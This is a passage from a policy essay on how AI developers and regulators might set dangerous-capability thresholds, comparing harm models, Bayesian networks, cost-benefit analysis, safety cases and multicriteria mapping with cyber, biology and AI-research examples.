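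Anterola and colleagues acknowledge how much of this is their own judgement. They chose baseline figures for the ten kinds of attack that would add up to the $500 billion estimate of global cybercrime. For attacks on large companies' networks, they used a 60% success rate from a test of the model, although their own step-by-step breakdown gave 8.4%. Their estimate of the added harm counts only the added attempts. If the original 80 million phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the harm would rise by a further $16 billion.

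Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on any of these figures. A model crosses it by completing all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. No model had done so before April 2026. Then OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two runs out of ten, and Mythos Preview completed six. Anterola and colleagues cite this shift to defend the threshold, and say it would stand even if the harm estimates changed.

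The harm model would have supported a much earlier threshold. Its estimate is $49.9 billion a year in harm from an AI model that never completes the attack, mostly through phishing and other simple crimes. That is about 50 times the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues take from California's definition of a catastrophe. They acknowledge that California's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total. Either the harm estimates are far too high or the threshold comes far too late for a limit of $1 billion. The first completed attack is a sensible warning sign, but it does not show that the risk has just become unacceptable.

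The rule is also less repeatable than it looks. To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, it requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the chosen interval, a single success is always enough. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would cross the threshold in 40% of ten-run tests, so two evaluators would disagree about it nearly half the time. Requiring the lower end to exceed 2% would mean the model needs at least two completions in ten runs. Evaluators must also fix how much computation the model may use, because success rates rose with more computation and showed no sign of levelling off.

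A common rule would still have fixed an inconsistency between the two companies. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, which did better on the test.

Biology still has no numerical threshold, partly because there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from, whereas bad estimates for cybercrime can be corrected using records of past crimes. Anterola and colleagues also found no test that covers the whole process of carrying out an attack, is still hard for current models and has been validated by outside groups. A test that covers only some steps can mislead because every step must succeed for the attack to succeed. If planning already succeeds half the time, perfect planning can only double the overall chance of success, but raising the chance of obtaining the pathogen from 1% to 10% would multiply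 that overall chance by ten. Their eventual threshold would therefore depend on how much AI helps with the hardest steps.

Their common threshold for AI research comes from the companies' existing ones and requires progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. By their calculation, Mythos Preview reached a factor of 2.66. Three months at five times the normal rate produces a year of extra progress, the same as a year at Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate. But a company that progressed at twice the normal rate for ten years would gain a decade of extra progress without ever crossing the common threshold. Companies can easily agree on a minimum they all already accept, but it may be too lenient.

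### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors that influence each other, with a probability for each combination. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, recommend using such networks for cyber thresholds and illustrate the idea with phishing. In this invented example, the chance that a phishing campaign succeeds depends on two factors:

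| | Weak email filters | Strong email filters |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes expert-level messages | 50% | 20% |
| The model does not | 12% | 5% |

Suppose half of all targets have weak filters, and analysts think there is a 30% chance that the model writes at expert level. The campaign then has a 16% chance of success. If new tests raise the 30% to 90%, the chance of success rises to 32%. Giving every target strong filters would then lower it to 18.5%. A developer can therefore update its risk estimate when evidence arrives and see which defences help most, while a weighted sum does neither well.

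The network needs many inputs. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes requires 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst simplifies it. Jackson and colleagues would combine test results, crime data and expert judgement, but they warn that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Checking the network is also difficult because no dataset records which risks were intolerable. Someone must keep revising its structure as attackers change their methods. If the developer's limit is 25%, the network can show that the model has exceeded it but not why the limit should be set there, which Jackson and colleagues accept is a question for society.

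### Putting a price on safety

Cost-benefit analysis converts harms and benefits into money, so, unlike MCDA, it can show whether even the best threshold does more good than harm. It needs a price for each harm. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million, a figure it took from road planning, though it thought higher values were appropriate for risks that people especially dislike.

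Suppose starting cyber safeguards early instead of at the middle threshold would prevent 20 expected deaths a year and cost £60 million in lost use. If preventing a death is valued at £1 million, the costs are three times the benefits, so the early threshold fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. It might still be necessary under the ALARP principle, if costs of three times the benefits are not "grossly" disproportionate.

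HSE treats cost-benefit analysis as only one factor in its decisions. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run adventure activities, even though deaths had been rare. Public consultation had shown that people expected a very high standard of care from organisations that look after the young, an expectation that would have been hard to express as a price per death.

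The benefits of AI may be even harder to price. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators looked to aviation to decide how much benefit could justify a death, and estimated aviation's benefits from company revenue. But much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI would not appear in an AI company's revenue. MCDA lets a panel weigh such benefits without a market price, but the panel's weights are no less subjective than an estimated price.

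### The Berkeley recommendations

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a generous safety margin. For example, they suggest that a model whose weights will be public should stay well below a human expert's ability, perhaps at half that level. They propose comparing people's performance with and without AI, and estimating the likelihood and severity of harm.

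They point out that a developer can compare either its average estimate or the upper end of its range with the threshold. In the laboratory trial with novices, the central estimate of AI's benefit was below a doubling but the upper end of the range was above it, so a model would cross a threshold set at a doubling only if the developer used the upper end. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the range includes the threshold. A cautious developer should apply the safeguards in the meantime, because such a study takes a long time.

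Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, which rules out a simple weighted sum. But deciding which risks are intolerable still requires a value judgement. Their threshold for weapons of mass destruction is crossed when a model is "substantially more useful" than existing sources, and they define "substantial" only as more than detectable. Two panels could interpret that very differently. They want regulators, not industry, to set the limits after consulting a wide range of people.

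### Arguments instead of fixed levels

A developer could also argue for the safety of each model separately instead of setting a fixed level. Anthropic moved in this direction for biology. Version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, called for "a compelling argument" that the model did not significantly increase the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams, according to Anterola and colleagues. The policy did not name the tests that would show a model had crossed a threshold.

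The same month, Anthropic said that its threshold for new weapons, read literally, covered "many models already", because those models gave significant help to people working on such weapons. Anthropic thought this reading missed the risks the policy was meant to address, and it revised the threshold in May. A company that argues case by case can correct a badly worded threshold, but it can also set aside an inconvenient one, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing.

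Engineers call a structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each step, a safety case. Raman and colleagues favour safety cases because the developer has to show that its model is safe, instead of regulators having to show that it is dangerous. The argument still needs a definition of "safe enough". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows that once a developer has set any two of the limit on risk, the model's ability and the safeguards, the third follows.

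Suppose the limit is 20 additional deaths a year. A model that would cause 100 without safeguards needs safeguards that prevent at least 80% of those deaths, and a model that would cause 400 needs safeguards that prevent at least 95%. If the best available safeguards prevent 90%, the developer should not release a model that would cause more than 200 without them. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before training ends, when the developer has less reason to want a particular answer. They think regulators should ultimately set the limit.

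### Mapping the disagreement

Multicriteria mapping, which Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex developed, shows how people disagree without seeking a joint answer. STEPS Centre's *Multicriteria Mapping* traces it to a 1997 project on genetically modified food that involved industry, government, academics and campaign groups. Each participant can add options and criteria, gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score, and explains the difference between the two. The analyst then compares the participants' results without averaging them.

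Suppose one participant uses the cyber panel's original weights but thinks the middle threshold (B) provides between 40% and 75% of the extra protection that the early one (A) offers over the late one (C). B's total then lies between 54 and 72, compared with 57.5 for A and 37.5 for C. This participant has ruled out C but can't yet choose between A and B. Another participant might reject all three thresholds because choosing any of them means assuming that the company will release the model. An ordinary MCDA panel could easily leave out that objection when it agrees on a list of options.

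Mapping sometimes reveals agreement too. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* describes a British health-policy exercise in which some policies came out clearly ahead despite wide disagreement. When no option is clearly ahead, someone else has to make the decision, so mapping suits an early public consultation better than the final choice of a threshold.

### Combining the methods

| Method | Is the threshold well reasoned? | Would another panel agree? | Can outsiders check it? |
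|---|---|---|---|
| MCDA | Trade-offs are explicit, but the winner may be too risky | Estimates and weights can differ | Yes, if the company publishes the model |
| Risk limit with a harm model | Directly connected to harm | Estimates can differ many times over | The arithmetic, but few of the inputs |
| Bayesian network | Shows how causes interact | Depends on the structure and probabilities | Only with specialist help |
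| Cost-benefit analysis | Shows whether safeguards are worthwhile | Depends on the prices | Yes, by trying other prices |
| Safety case | Can fit one model closely | There is no fixed level to reproduce | Only with access to the evidence |
| Multicriteria mapping | Explains each view, but sets no threshold | Depends on who takes part | Yes, person by person |
| Simple agreed rule | Often weakly connected to harm | Usually, except near the cut-off | Yes, if the test is standard |

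A panel with a harm model can apply a risk limit first, then compare the remaining thresholds by MCDA. Suppose experts estimate that the cyber model would still cause $0.5 billion of harm a year under threshold A, $1.85 billion under B and $5 billion under C. If a regulator sets a limit of $2 billion, the panel rules out C and compares A and B on its original scales, where B still scores higher. If the limit is $1 billion, only A meets it, so the panel doesn't need to compare thresholds.

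If the true harm from B could be twice the estimate, it might exceed the $2 billion limit, so the regulator should say in advance whether the limit applies to the average or to a cautious upper estimate. A Bayesian network could supply the range of likely harm for cyberattacks. For biology, where that range may be too wide to exclude anything, the developer would have to rely more on the error-cost rule for acting under uncertainty.

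After the panel chooses a threshold, a safety case could show whether a particular model and its safeguards stay within the limit. The company would then have both a promise made in advance and an argument specific to the model.

### When is a simple rule enough?

Models can change faster than a panel can work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten simulated network attacks, and by April Mythos Preview had completed six. Large environmental analyses take about six months at the short end of the range, and a panel that took that long from February would have reported in August. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision.

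Suppose a rough rule provides 80% of the benefit of a panel's threshold and is available immediately. Waiting six months for the panel, with no rule in the meantime, would be worthwhile only if its threshold then remained useful for at least two years. Few AI thresholds have lasted that long. It would be better to adopt the rough rule now and replace it if the panel produces a better threshold.

A simple rule is enough when the safeguard is cheap and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring or another round of tests, or when every plausible threshold leads to the same action. If a model has already passed thresholds A, B and C, a panel doesn't need to choose between them before the company turns on its safeguards. A simpler rule can also protect people almost as well. American regulators once had three separate limits for the main dangers of a rocket launch, each of 30 in a million. To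 make licensing easier, they replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the old total of 90.

A panel is worth the time when the safeguard would keep a valuable model from the public for months, or when starting the safeguard late could allow irreversible harm. Even then, the company can follow a cautious temporary rule while the panel works, and publish the date when that rule expires or comes up for review.
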